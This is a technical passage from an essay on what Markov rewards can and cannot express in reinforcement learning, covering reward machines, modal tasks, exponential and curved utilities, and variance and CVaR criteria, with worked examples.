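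Miura proved that a single reward with a minimum can separate the two groups of policies exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. With several rewards, the condition is only that no single unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. A deterministic policy is a corner of the space of occupancy measures, so it never matches a mixture of other points. Several rewards can therefore separate any two groups of deterministic policies, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure, as in the steady-state example. Separation requires at most one reward per unacceptable policy.

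This guarantee does not extend to random policies. The policy with q₁ = q₂ = ½ repeats a route half the time, but it lies midway between the two acceptable corners. It therefore meets any minimums that both corners meet, and an agent that can randomize could choose it.

### Adding memory to the state

Whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state contains. If the designer splits S₂ into two states, one for each route the agent could have taken in the first run, they can give a reward of 1 for "long" after short and for "short" after long, and 0 for everything else. Every policy that takes both routes then has a return of 1, and every deterministic policy that repeats a route has a return of 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the original opposite-actions example with a simple procedure of this kind for constructing states,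 according to Bowling and colleagues. On the grid, the state only needs to record the direction of the last move, so that the reward can penalize any change.

A reward machine is a systematic way to add such memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as a machine with a finite number of internal states, each of which determines which reward function applies. After each step the agent takes, the machine's next internal state depends on the current one and on what just happened. A machine with one internal state is an ordinary Markov reward. Two internal states are enough for the robot that should open a door only after knocking. A knock moves the machine from the first state to the second, and opening the door earns a reward only in the second.

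*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses the example of Office World, a simulated office where an agent must complete subtasks in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for them. A reward machine records which subtasks the agent has completed. If the agent treats the environment state and machine state together as one larger state, the reward is Markov again. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves for a similar device that a policy based only on this larger state can be optimal for the original, history-dependent objective.

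The main drawback is the number of states. If the environment has n states and the machine has m, the agent may have to learn what to do in n × m combinations. Completing ten subtasks in a fixed order requires only 11 machine states, one for each possible number of completed subtasks from 0 to 10. If the agent may complete them in any order, the machine has to record which ones are done, and the number rises to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The state could even record the whole history. As shown earlier, this makes any utility over finite trajectories expressible, but it can require far too much memory.

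Some goals require unlimited memory. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It cannot count without limit, which it would need to do to check whether an agent has taken the two routes equally often over an unlimited number of runs. For risk-averse goals, the useful thing to remember is often a number, the return accumulated so far.

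The designer must also know what to record, and the agent must be able to observe it. If chance decided the first route and the agent couldn't see which one it was, the agent could pick the other route only half the time. To find what to record, Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, learn a reward machine directly from data. Their method looks for the hidden events that change the reward, without needing a person to name possible events in advance. They formulate the search as an integer linear program, which is in general much harder to solve than the linear programs described above, and test it on Office World and a new domain, Breakfastworld.

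### Other ways to specify an objective

Memory helps only with goals that are expected values over trajectories. Suppose a designer wants the agent to reach a goal with a probability of at least 50 percent and doesn't care how far above 50 percent it gets. Expected return is linear in the probabilities of trajectories, so if it rises with the probability of reaching the goal up to 50 percent, it must keep rising beyond that, however much of the past is recorded.

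*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rohan Subramani and colleagues, compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including this one. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy order that the other can. The comparison covers policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. For all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, Subramani and colleagues determined whether the first is at least as expressive as the second.

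| Formalism | What it maximizes | A ranking it can express | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Fewer long routes are better | By the probability of taking each route once |
| Reward machine | The same sum, with finite memory | By the probability of taking each route once | All policies that eventually arrive tie, and the rest are worse |
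| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the trajectory is true | All policies that eventually arrive tie, and the rest are worse | A strict order of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | By how often the agent is at its goal in the long run | By what happens only in the first few steps |
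| Function of the expected return | Any chosen function of the discounted sum's expected value | All probabilities of at least 50 percent tie | By the probability of taking each route once |

Markov rewards and reward machines cannot express a preference only for eventual arrival at a goal, because their expected returns change continuously with the policy. Suppose an agent sets off for its goal with probability p at each step and otherwise waits. It is certain to arrive eventually if p is above zero, and never arrives if p is zero. A designer who cares only about eventual arrival therefore ranks all positive values of p equally and zero below them. But a continuous function that has the same value for every positive p must also have that value at zero, so the expected return cannot match this ranking.

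Temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually arrives", can express this jump. But each statement is either true or false of a trajectory, so when nothing is random, every deterministic policy scores either 0 or 1. A single statement therefore cannot rank three such policies in a strict order.

Two of the most expressive formalisms, arbitrary functions of several expected returns and arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure, can express exactly the same policy orders, because the designer can use a separate reward to count each kind of transition. With 10 states and 4 actions, this would take up to 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 rewards. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing so many may be infeasible, and they suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable in general.

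They did not study this trade-off in detail. Abel and Ho include it in a list of eleven "goal languages" and record whether each supports dynamic programming, the efficient step-by-step calculation that Markov rewards allow. Long-run averages, constraints and temporal logic express more than Markov rewards do and still support dynamic programming. Absolute priorities among several rewards also express more, but do not support it. So when a Markov reward cannot express a goal, a designer may still be able to use a language that allows efficient computation.

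### Goals about what is possible

So far the environment has been known, but designers often must write a reward before knowing which of several environments the agent will face. Abel and colleagues show that one linear program can cover a finite list of environments by combining their constraints. They also show that there may be no single reward that expresses a task in all of the environments, even if the task is expressible in each one separately.

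In their example, the agent should take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the task amounts to getting to X and staying there. In the second environment the effects are reversed, so the agent must get to Y and stay there. A reward that depends only on the state must be higher in X for the first environment and higher in Y for the second, so no single reward of this kind works in both. The example depends on that restriction, since a reward of 1 for the correct action in each state would work in both environments.

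Skalse and Abate describe a class of goals for which rewarding actions doesn't help either. They call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. "Always be able to return to the starting state" is modal because the agent must keep the option of returning but need not use it. To formalize these tasks, they let the reward depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For instance, the agent could get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start.

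A robot starts in a hall and can stay there or enter a room. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The designer cares only that the robot can always return to the hall. Staying in the hall and entering the room to wait there forever are therefore equally good policies in the first building, but entering is worse in the second. Yet each policy produces the same states and actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward gives it the same return in both and can't make the policies tie in one building and differ in the other. Letting the reward depend on the full history doesn't help, because a robot that never tries to leave the room has the same history in both.

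Skalse and Abate prove this in general. For any modal task and any single environment, some Markov reward produces the right policy order. But no single Markov reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on transition probabilities affects the policy order only in ways that an ordinary reward could match. They consider rewards made for a single environment inadequate, since the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and reinforcement learning is often meant for environments that nobody has mapped. This objection is weaker when an accurate model exists, because a computer can then work out which states allow a return.

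Modal goals can also make an agent more robust. An agent trained in a simulator to avoid unsafe states may learn to pass very close to them, which is dangerous if the simulator underestimates the risk. Training it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors. Researchers have built specialized algorithms for some modal tasks, mainly to prevent unwanted side effects.

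## Risk aversion by curving the return

An agent that maximizes expected return is risk-neutral about its return, meaning it ranks lotteries over returns by their mean alone. "Risk-neutral" is ambiguous unless one says what the agent is neutral about, because the same agent can be risk-averse about money. Skalse and Abate compare $900,000 for certain with an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, but most people would take the sure amount. If a designer makes the reward the square root of the money, the sure amount gives a reward of 949 and the gamble an expected reward of 707 (half of 1,414), so the agent takes the sure amount too.

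Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, one that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. A person with such a utility would rather receive the mean of any gamble for certain than take the gamble. If the return G measures something the designer cares about, such as money earned, a designer who wants the agent to be risk-averse about it needs a second reward function whose return is f(G) for some concave f.

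### One payoff or an accumulated sum

If all the money arrives in a single payment, the designer can apply f to that payment. Each trajectory in the small MDP has at most one nonzero reward, so the designer can replace 5 and 11 with their square roots, 2.24 and 3.32. As shown earlier, this makes the agent go short. Skalse and Abate introduce risk aversion with the same numbers, a reliable 5 against an even chance of 11 or 0. In this environment, an ordinary Markov reward can express the preference for the reliable 5.

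Risk aversion is harder to express with a reward when it applies to an accumulated sum. Suppose an agent earns money on the way to a state X, where it chooses between a sure 2 and a 50% chance of 5, and then the task ends. Its utility is the square root of its total undiscounted earnings.

| Earned before X | Sure 2 | Half chance of 5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √2 = 1.41 | ½√0 + ½√5 = 1.12 | Sure 2 |
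| 4 | √6 = 2.45 | ½√4 + ½√9 = 2.5 | Gamble |

The agent's preference switches when its past earnings reach 1.125, even though its state is the same. This violates memorylessness, so no Markov reward can express the square-root preferences, even with a separate multiplier for each transition.

Adding up the square roots of the payments gives a Markov reward, but it expresses a different goal from taking the square root of the total. Suppose each of two steps pays either 4 or nothing. If one coin toss decides both payments together, the total is 8 or 0. If the toss decides which of the two steps pays, the total is always 4. Each step pays 4 half the time in both cases, so the expected sum of the square roots is 2 in both. The expected square root of the total is 1.41 in the first case and 2 in the second. Curving the total suits someone who saves all the money, but someone who spends it as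 it arrives is better described by curving each payment.

### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate prove a general result for discount factors of at least 0.5 and below 1. Suppose two Markov reward functions rank all endless sequences of states and actions in the same order. Then their returns differ only by a positive scale and a shift:

G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0

An increasing function f that is not a straight line preserves the order of returns but is not a scale and shift. So f(G) cannot be the return of any Markov reward. Skalse and Abate apply this to exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities. (Their printed formula for exponential utility, 1 − e^(αc) with α > 0, has a sign error, since it falls as c rises. The result is unaffected because it covers both signs of α.)

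The theorem follows from a short argument. Repeating one state-action pair forever gives a return proportional to its reward, so the two reward functions agree on which pairs are best and worst. We can scale and shift both functions so that the worst pair has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. If a pair has a reward of x under the first function, then using that pair once and repeating the worst pair forever after gives a return of x.

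When γ = 1/2, some sequence of only the best and worst pairs also has a return of x, because its rewards work like the digits of a binary number. Such a sequence also exists when γ is larger. The two sequences have equal returns under the first reward function, so they must have equal returns under the second. The second therefore also gives the pair a reward of x, so the scaled reward functions are identical.

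Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5. It does need some lower limit on γ. Suppose γ = 0.1 and an agent has three actions with rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. Everything after the present step is worth at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is less than the gap between any two rewards, so the first step at which two sequences differ always decides which is better. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 changes no comparison, but the new return can't be obtained by scaling and shifting the old one. Such cases matter little in practice, since designers typically choose a γ of at least 0.9.

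The theorem also covers every conceivable sequence, including those that the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines how much the agent has earned so far, so the designer can produce any transformation of the return, as in the small MDP. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, again because it relies on rewards made for a single environment. For example, the rewards of 2.24 and 3.32 would no longer express the square root of total earnings if the agent could arrive in S with 4 already earned.

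### The exponential exception

One kind of curved utility makes past earnings irrelevant. Let λ be a positive number that measures risk aversion, and let the utility of a fragment h be

u(h) = 1 − e^(−λG(h))

without discounting. If a transition t with reward r comes first, the return becomes r + G(h), so

u(t·h) = 1 − e^(−λr)e^(−λG(h)) = (1 − e^(−λr)) + e^(−λr)u(h)

This is a reward of 1 − e^(−λr) with a multiplier of e^(−λr), the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call an affine-reward MDP. Past earnings multiply every later difference in utility by the same positive number, so they can't reverse a preference. At λ = 0.2, the sure 2 is worth 0.330 and the half chance of 5 is worth 0.316. After earnings of 4, the values are 0.699 and 0.693. The sure 2 is still better, though the difference has been multiplied by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45.

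Linear and exponential utilities are the only smooth, strictly increasing ones with this property. If past earnings of c never affect a choice between gambles, then u(x + c) and u(x) represent the same preferences over gambles on x. By the uniqueness theorem for utility,

u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c)

for some positive a(c). The slope of u at x + c is therefore a(c) times its slope at x. Only a constant slope or an exponential one changes by a factor that depends on c but not on x. A constant slope gives a risk-neutral agent, a falling exponential slope a risk-averse one, and a rising exponential slope a risk-seeking one.

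Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the difference with a gambler who can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins each bet with probability 0.6. With square-root utility, the best stake is always 5/13 of current capital, which is 3.85 out of 10 or 38.5 out of 100. With exponential utility and λ = 0.2, the best stake is about 1.01 at any level of capital, provided the gambler may borrow, so the gambler can choose it without knowing how much money they have.

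*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) introduced exponential utility to MDPs. Ronald Howard and James Matheson maximized the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. At λ = 0.2, the half chance of 5 has a certainty equivalent of 1.90. Their methods use dynamic programming, the same kind of step-by-step calculation that Markov rewards allow.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that the only scores dynamic programming on the original states can optimize exactly in every MDP are the mean, exponential utility and scores that produce the same ranking as one of these. The result covers undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, and scores that change continuously with the distribution of the return. It holds even for algorithms that track the whole distribution instead of a single number.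 The proof relies on two requirements. Independence makes the score equivalent to an expected utility. The second requirement, that adding the same amount to all returns must not reverse a preference, leaves only linear and exponential utilities.

Negative rewards make exponential utility harder to use. At λ = 0.2, a step with reward −1 has a multiplier of e^0.2, or about 1.22, while the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows at most 1. Multipliers above 1 can also make expected utility minus infinity when the expected return is finite. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step and ends after each step with probability 0.1, so its expected return is −10. Each extra step makes a run 0.9 times as likely but multiplies e^(−λG) by 1.22. The product grows by about 10 percent per step, so the expected utility is minus infinity. A task that ends with probability 0.15 per step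 has a better expected return, −6.7, but its expected utility is also minus infinity. An agent with λ = 0.2 would therefore have no preference between the two tasks.

### Discounting and the risk parameter

Discounting breaks the simple recursion for exponential utility. The return after a transition with reward r is now r + γG(h), so

e^(−λ(r + γG(h))) = e^(−λr)e^(−(λγ)G(h))

After one step, the agent evaluates the rest of the task with risk parameter λγ instead of λ. After n steps the parameter is λγⁿ, so the agent becomes steadily less risk-averse.

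An agent is indifferent between a sure 2 and a 50% chance of 5 when the parameter is about 0.165. If the agent starts with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, its parameter is 0.18 after one step and 0.162 after two. It should therefore take the sure 2 if it reaches X within one step and gamble if it arrives later. The choice changes because discounting has shrunk the stakes to 1.62 and 4.05 by the second step, and exponential utility is closer to a straight line over a smaller range.

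The best policy may therefore have to depend on time. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) notes that optimal policies for discounted exponential utility need not be stationary, meaning they may choose different actions in the same state at different times. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives the example of a traveler whose preference between two routes changes only because time has passed. According to *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021), the best policy also depends on time in continuous-time models, though not on accumulated cost. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) calls the non-stationarity intrinsic.

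Evan Porteus proposed a way around the problem in 1975, which is to keep the risk parameter fixed. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting value of an action as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) − (γ/λ) ln E[e^(−λV(s′))]

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The agent replaces the uncertain future with its certainty equivalent and then discounts that amount. At λ = 0.2, it compares 2 with 1.90 whenever it reaches X, so it always takes the sure 2. A stationary policy is optimal under this criterion, but the criterion is no longer the expected exponential utility of the discounted return.

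The two criteria can recommend different policies. Naskar and colleagues cite a bound from *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) on how much the results can differ. It applies to tasks that have nonnegative rewards and end under every stationary policy. If the expected length is at most K steps, the best values of E[e^(−λG)] under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − γ), apart from a small difference in how the papers scale λ. These values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when γ is very close to 1. For K = 20, the bound is 0.2 when γ = 0.99 and 2 when γ = 0.9, which is larger than any possible difference.

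Naskar and colleagues tested whether Porteus's criterion still produces cautious behavior. Their agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −30 for falling. The shortest route runs along the edge, where the agent slips with probability 0.02. It never slips in the top row. With γ = 0.9, an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm learned the route along the edge. Two algorithms for Porteus's criterion learned safer routes when the risk parameter was 10, and one of them behaved much like the risk-neutral algorithm when the parameter was 0.0001. The experiment shows that the agents became more cautious. It does not show that they came close to maximizing exponential utility, because the bound above does not apply to tasks with negative rewards like this one.

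### Carrying the accumulated return in the state

For other curved utilities, the usual remedy is to add the accumulated return to the state. Bäuerle and Rieder trace the idea to work by David Kreps in 1977. If y is the amount earned so far and f is the utility function, the designer can replace an undiscounted reward r with

f(y + r) − f(y)

As in the earlier construction from whole histories, each step's reward is the utility that the step adds, but here the agent needs to remember only y. With square-root utility and y = 0, the sure 2 in X is again worth 1.41 and the gamble 1.12. With y = 4, the sure 2 is worth √6 − √4 = 0.45 and the gamble ½(√9 − √4) = 0.5. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of these rewards is risk-neutral about the new return and risk-averse about the original one.

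The designer must also decide where y starts. If the agent works for a company that already has 10,000, the relevant utility may be the square root of the company's total wealth. The half chance of 5 is then worth about 2.4998 for certain, which is almost its mean of 2.5. A risk-neutral reward is a good approximation when the stakes are small compared with what the owner already has. With exponential utility, the designer doesn't have to make this decision, because the starting amount doesn't affect the agent's choices.

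With discounting, the effect of a new reward depends on how much the discount has already shrunk it. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add a second number to the state, the accumulated discount γⁿ, though some utilities require less extra information in the state.

| Utility of the return | Added to the state without discounting | Added to the state with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | Nothing |
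| Exponential | Nothing | Accumulated discount |
| Power, such as the square root | Accumulated return | Accumulated return divided by accumulated discount |
| Other curved utilities | Accumulated return | Both numbers |

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues, calls the ratio in the third row the agent's stock. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to

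c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the past and the future on the same scale, because at every step the stock plus the remaining return equals the starting stock plus the whole return, divided by γⁿ. The stock is enough if that common factor can't reverse a preference. For an expected utility, this requires a number α between 0 and 1 such that

f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every x. The square root satisfies this condition with α = √γ as long as the stock is never negative, but exponential utility does not. When the condition holds, Ávila Pires and colleagues give a reward on the enlarged state,

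αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

whose expected return, with α as the discount factor, ranks policies by the expected utility of the original return. Suppose γ = 0.81, so that α = 0.9 for the square root, and the agent receives 4 and then 5. Its stock goes from 0 to 4.94 and then to 12.27. The new rewards are 2 and 0.93, and 2 + 0.9 × 0.93 = 2.84, which is the square root of the discounted return, 4 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.05.

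Without discounting, the condition holds for every f. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their dynamic programming method can then optimize any expected utility if the task has a limited number of steps. For endless discounted tasks, their guarantee also requires the slope of f to be bounded. This excludes the square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. Bäuerle and Rieder's method covers the square root in endless tasks if all rewards are positive and bounded.

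As with reward machines, this increases the number of states. If an agent can earn any whole number from 0 to 10 on each of 100 steps, its total can take 1,001 values. Marthe and colleagues describe such methods as needing much more computation in practice.

Neural networks can reduce this extra work by generalizing from one stock to another. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent called DηN with the utility −|x|, which is highest when the stock plus the remaining return is zero. A starting stock of −3 therefore makes the agent aim for a return of 3, so one trained agent can pursue many targets. On a 4-by-4 grid with rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, targets of 7, 3 and −4 produced average returns of 6.95, 3.00 and −3.96 over 30 training runs.

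The same approach worked less evenly in the video game Pong, where each point won or lost counts as 1 or −1. Requests for 2 and −4 produced averages of 1.90 and −3.97, but a request for 4 produced only 2.26. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of high scores. They also had to shorten the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because at γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts for only 0.32. Even then, the agent matched its targets only after the researchers reused each recorded game with many different starting stocks, which they could do because the stock does not affect how the game responds to an action.

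## Variance, quantile and tail-risk criteria

Applying a concave utility function to the return expresses risk aversion within expected utility theory. Many criteria from finance instead score the distribution of the return Z by its spread or lower tail. These criteria violate the Independence axiom, so in general no reward function can reproduce their rankings, even one that depends on the entire history.

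### Three criteria

Mean minus variance penalizes spread:

E[Z] − λVar(Z)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, trace the idea to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is a quantile, the smallest number z such that the return is z or less with probability at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases:

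CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(Z) dβ

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) calls CVaR a gold standard in banking regulation.

In the small MDP, going short returns 5 for certain, so its value is 5 under every criterion. Going long has a mean return of 5.5 and a variance of 5.5², or 30.25.

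| Criterion | Short | Long | Choice in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.5 | Long |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 5 | 2.48 | Short |
| VaR at level 0.25 | 5 | 0 | Short |
| VaR at level 0.75 | 5 | 11 | Long |
| CVaR at level 0.25 | 5 | 0 | Short |
| CVaR at level 0.75 | 5 | 3.67 | Short |

The worst three quarters of the long gamble contain every unlucky case and half of the lucky ones, so their average is (½ × 0 + ¼ × 11)/¾ = 3.67. CVaR favors going long only at levels above 11/12, and mean minus λ times variance favors it only if λ is below about 0.017.

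VaR does not depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. If the unlucky ending gave a reward of −1,000, the long gamble's VaR at level 0.75 would still be 11, but its CVaR would fall to −663. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) lists this sensitivity to large losses among CVaR's advantages.

A variance penalty can also lower a gamble's score when its good outcome improves. With λ = 0.1, raising the lucky reward from 11 to 20 lowers the score of going long from 2.48 to 0. With λ = 0.2, the original long gamble scores −0.55, so the agent prefers the action "stop", which gives a sure 0, to a gamble that never returns less than 0. CVaR avoids this problem because it never scores one lottery below another if the first lottery's returns are at least as high in every case.

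### The break with Independence

Under mean minus variance with λ = 1, a sure 0 ties with an even chance of 0 or 2, since both score 0. Independence requires them to remain tied when each is mixed half-half with a sure 4, but the mixture with the sure 0 scores −2 and the mixture with the gamble scores −0.25. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their means. For the sure 0, the parts have no variance and the variance of the means is 4. The gamble's mean of 1 is closer to 4, so the variance of the means is only 2.25, and the gamble's own variance adds 0.5.

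Marthe and colleagues point out that quantiles violate Independence too. In the small MDP, short scores 5 and long scores 0 under both VaR and CVaR at level ½. We then mix each option 50-50 with a guaranteed lucky ending.

| Mixture | Possible returns | VaR at level ½ | CVaR at level ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half short, half lucky | 5 (50%), 11 (50%) | 5 | 5 |
| Half long, half lucky | 0 (25%), 11 (75%) | 11 | 5.5 |

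Both criteria now rank the mixture with long higher. The worst half of each mixture has the same distribution as the original option, so CVaR now ranks short and long by their means. Ranking by expected utility can't produce such a reversal, so none of the three criteria is the expected value of a utility function of the return.

Two of them come close, however. The variance is the smallest value of E[(Z − y)²] over all numbers y, and CVaR has a similar form:

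E[Z] − λVar(Z) = max over y of E[Z − λ(Z − y)²]

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of E[b − max(b − Z, 0)/α]

For a fixed y or b, the right side is an ordinary expected utility. But the best y or b depends on the lottery, so the utility function changes from one lottery to the next.

These formulas also imply that tossing a coin between two policies never scores higher than the average of their scores, so an agent gains nothing by randomizing. Randomizing can help, however, when the variance is capped. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) consider a choice between a sure 0 and an action whose reward has mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may not exceed 0.5, an agent can earn a positive mean only by randomizing.

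### Finding the best policy by adding memory

Bowling and colleagues describe a task in which an agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two values of the first reward are equally likely. An agent that always chooses 1 ends with a total of 1 or 2, which has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. An agent that chooses the opposite of the first reward always ends with 1. If the objective is the mean minus λ times the variance, the second policy is better when 1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ, that is, when λ > 2.

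This policy depends on the first payment, which the state does not record, so no Markov reward can make it the only optimal policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal γ-indifference and say a designer can overcome it by augmenting the state.

If the state is augmented to record the first payment, a reward of 1 for picking the opposite and 0 otherwise gives the right best policy. But augmentation doesn't reproduce the whole ranking of policies, as we can see from the scores for λ = 4.

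| Pick after chance pays 0 | Pick after chance pays 1 | Mean | Variance | Mean − 4 × variance | Expected utility with y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The policies in the top three rows differ only in the probability q of picking 1 after chance has paid 1, which is 0, ½ and 1. Mean minus variance ranks q = ½ and q = 1 equal, and q = 0 above both. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even one that depends on the whole history, because expected return is linear in q, so a tie between q = ½ and q = 1 would make q = 0 tie with them. Bowling and colleagues' diagnosis is therefore incomplete, because the criterion also violates Independence, and adding memory cannot fix that. *Optimizing Return Distributions with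 Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that an objective that is not an expected utility has no equivalent reward, even when the state includes the accumulated return.

Xia and Yu's algorithm uses augmentation only to find the best policy. It starts with a guess y, which they call the pseudo mean, and finds the policy with the highest expected value of Z − λ(Z − y)². This problem is an ordinary MDP once the state includes the accumulated reward. The algorithm then sets y to the mean return of that policy and repeats.

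The algorithm can get stuck on a policy that isn't the best. In the example with λ = 4, starting at y = 1 gives the best policy immediately. If the algorithm starts at y = 1.5, the optimal policy for that y is always picking 1. The mean of that policy is also 1.5, so the algorithm stops there, with a score of 0.5 instead of 1. In Xia and Yu's experiments, it always found the best policy for portfolio selection and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

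Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their construction, the task either ends at once with a return of 0 or continues for n steps, and at each step the agent gains or loses a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so finding such a policy means dividing the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem. They also give algorithms that run in manageable time when the rewards are small whole numbers.

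For CVaR, the outer search is over b. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011, and *Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends it to spectral risk measures, a wider family of criteria. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that trying evenly spaced values of b is enough to get as close as desired to the best CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same augmentation to rewards learned from unreliable human judgments.

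### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent that reevaluates its options as it goes may not carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Suppose λ = 4 and the random reward has just come out as 1. The plan is to pick 0, for a total of 1, but picking 1 would now give a total of 2, and neither choice involves any remaining uncertainty. If the agent picks 1 for this reason, it ends up following the policy of always picking 1, which scored only 0.5 at the outset. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that a decision maker who sticks to the original criterion may even seek losses after unexpectedly large gains, to keep the variance low.

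CVaR has the same problem. Suppose an agent receives 11 at once with probability ½ and otherwise arrives in S. Planning to go long and planning to go short then give the two mixtures from the Independence example, spread out over time. Before the chance event, the plan to go long has a CVaR of 5.5 at level ½, and the plan to go short has a CVaR of 5. But once the agent is in S, going long has a CVaR of 0 and going short still has 5, so it goes short. Before the chance event, the agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 of every possible return to commit itself to going long.

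One response is a nested risk measure, which applies the criterion at every step to the reward plus the score of the next state. The agent then plans to go short from the beginning and has no reason to change its plan later. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that, unlike nested measures, CVaR of the total return may require a policy that depends on history.

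Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose the agent goes through the small MDP 100 times. Always going long gives a total with a mean of 550 and a CVaR of 506 at level ½, both better than the 500 from always going short. But nested CVaR scores each long run at 0 and therefore scores 100 of them at 0, as if the agent were certain to be unlucky every time, so the agent still goes short.

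The other response is precommitment: the agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. Using the formulas with y and b, it can do this without storing the whole plan. With b = 11 and α = ½, returns of 11, 5 and 0 have utilities of 11, −1 and −11. An agent in S that still uses these utilities compares −1 for short with an average of 0 for long, so it goes long as planned. Once b is fixed, the agent maximizes an expected utility, so its plans stay consistent.

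### Updating the risk level

Instead of remembering b, an agent could update its risk level α. CVaR at level α is also the lowest mean return that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each one by at most 1/α. In the example with an immediate 11, α = ½, so the adversary can make arrival in S certain by doubling its probability. It then can't change any probabilities from S onward, so the risk level in S is 1 and the agent should maximize the mean there, which again means going long.

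Godbout and Durand describe how Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in 2015. Its state includes the current risk level, which is convenient because it always lies between 0 and 1. Others built on the method until a 2023 paper gave examples in which it returned a suboptimal policy.

A small change to the example shows what can go wrong. Replace the immediate 11 with 8. Planning to go short has a CVaR of 5 at level ½, and planning to go long has a CVaR of 4. In the algorithm's calculation, the adversary gives S some probability w, and the agent then picks the best action for risk level w. If w is above 11/12 the agent goes long, and if it is below 11/12 the agent goes short. The adversary does best at exactly 11/12, where both actions score 5 in S, and the total is

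11/12 × 5 + 1/12 × 8 = 5.25

No policy achieves 5.25. The calculation lets the agent change its action in response to w, but a real policy must fix one action. Since the two actions tie at this risk level, the algorithm may return the plan to go long, whose true CVaR is 4.

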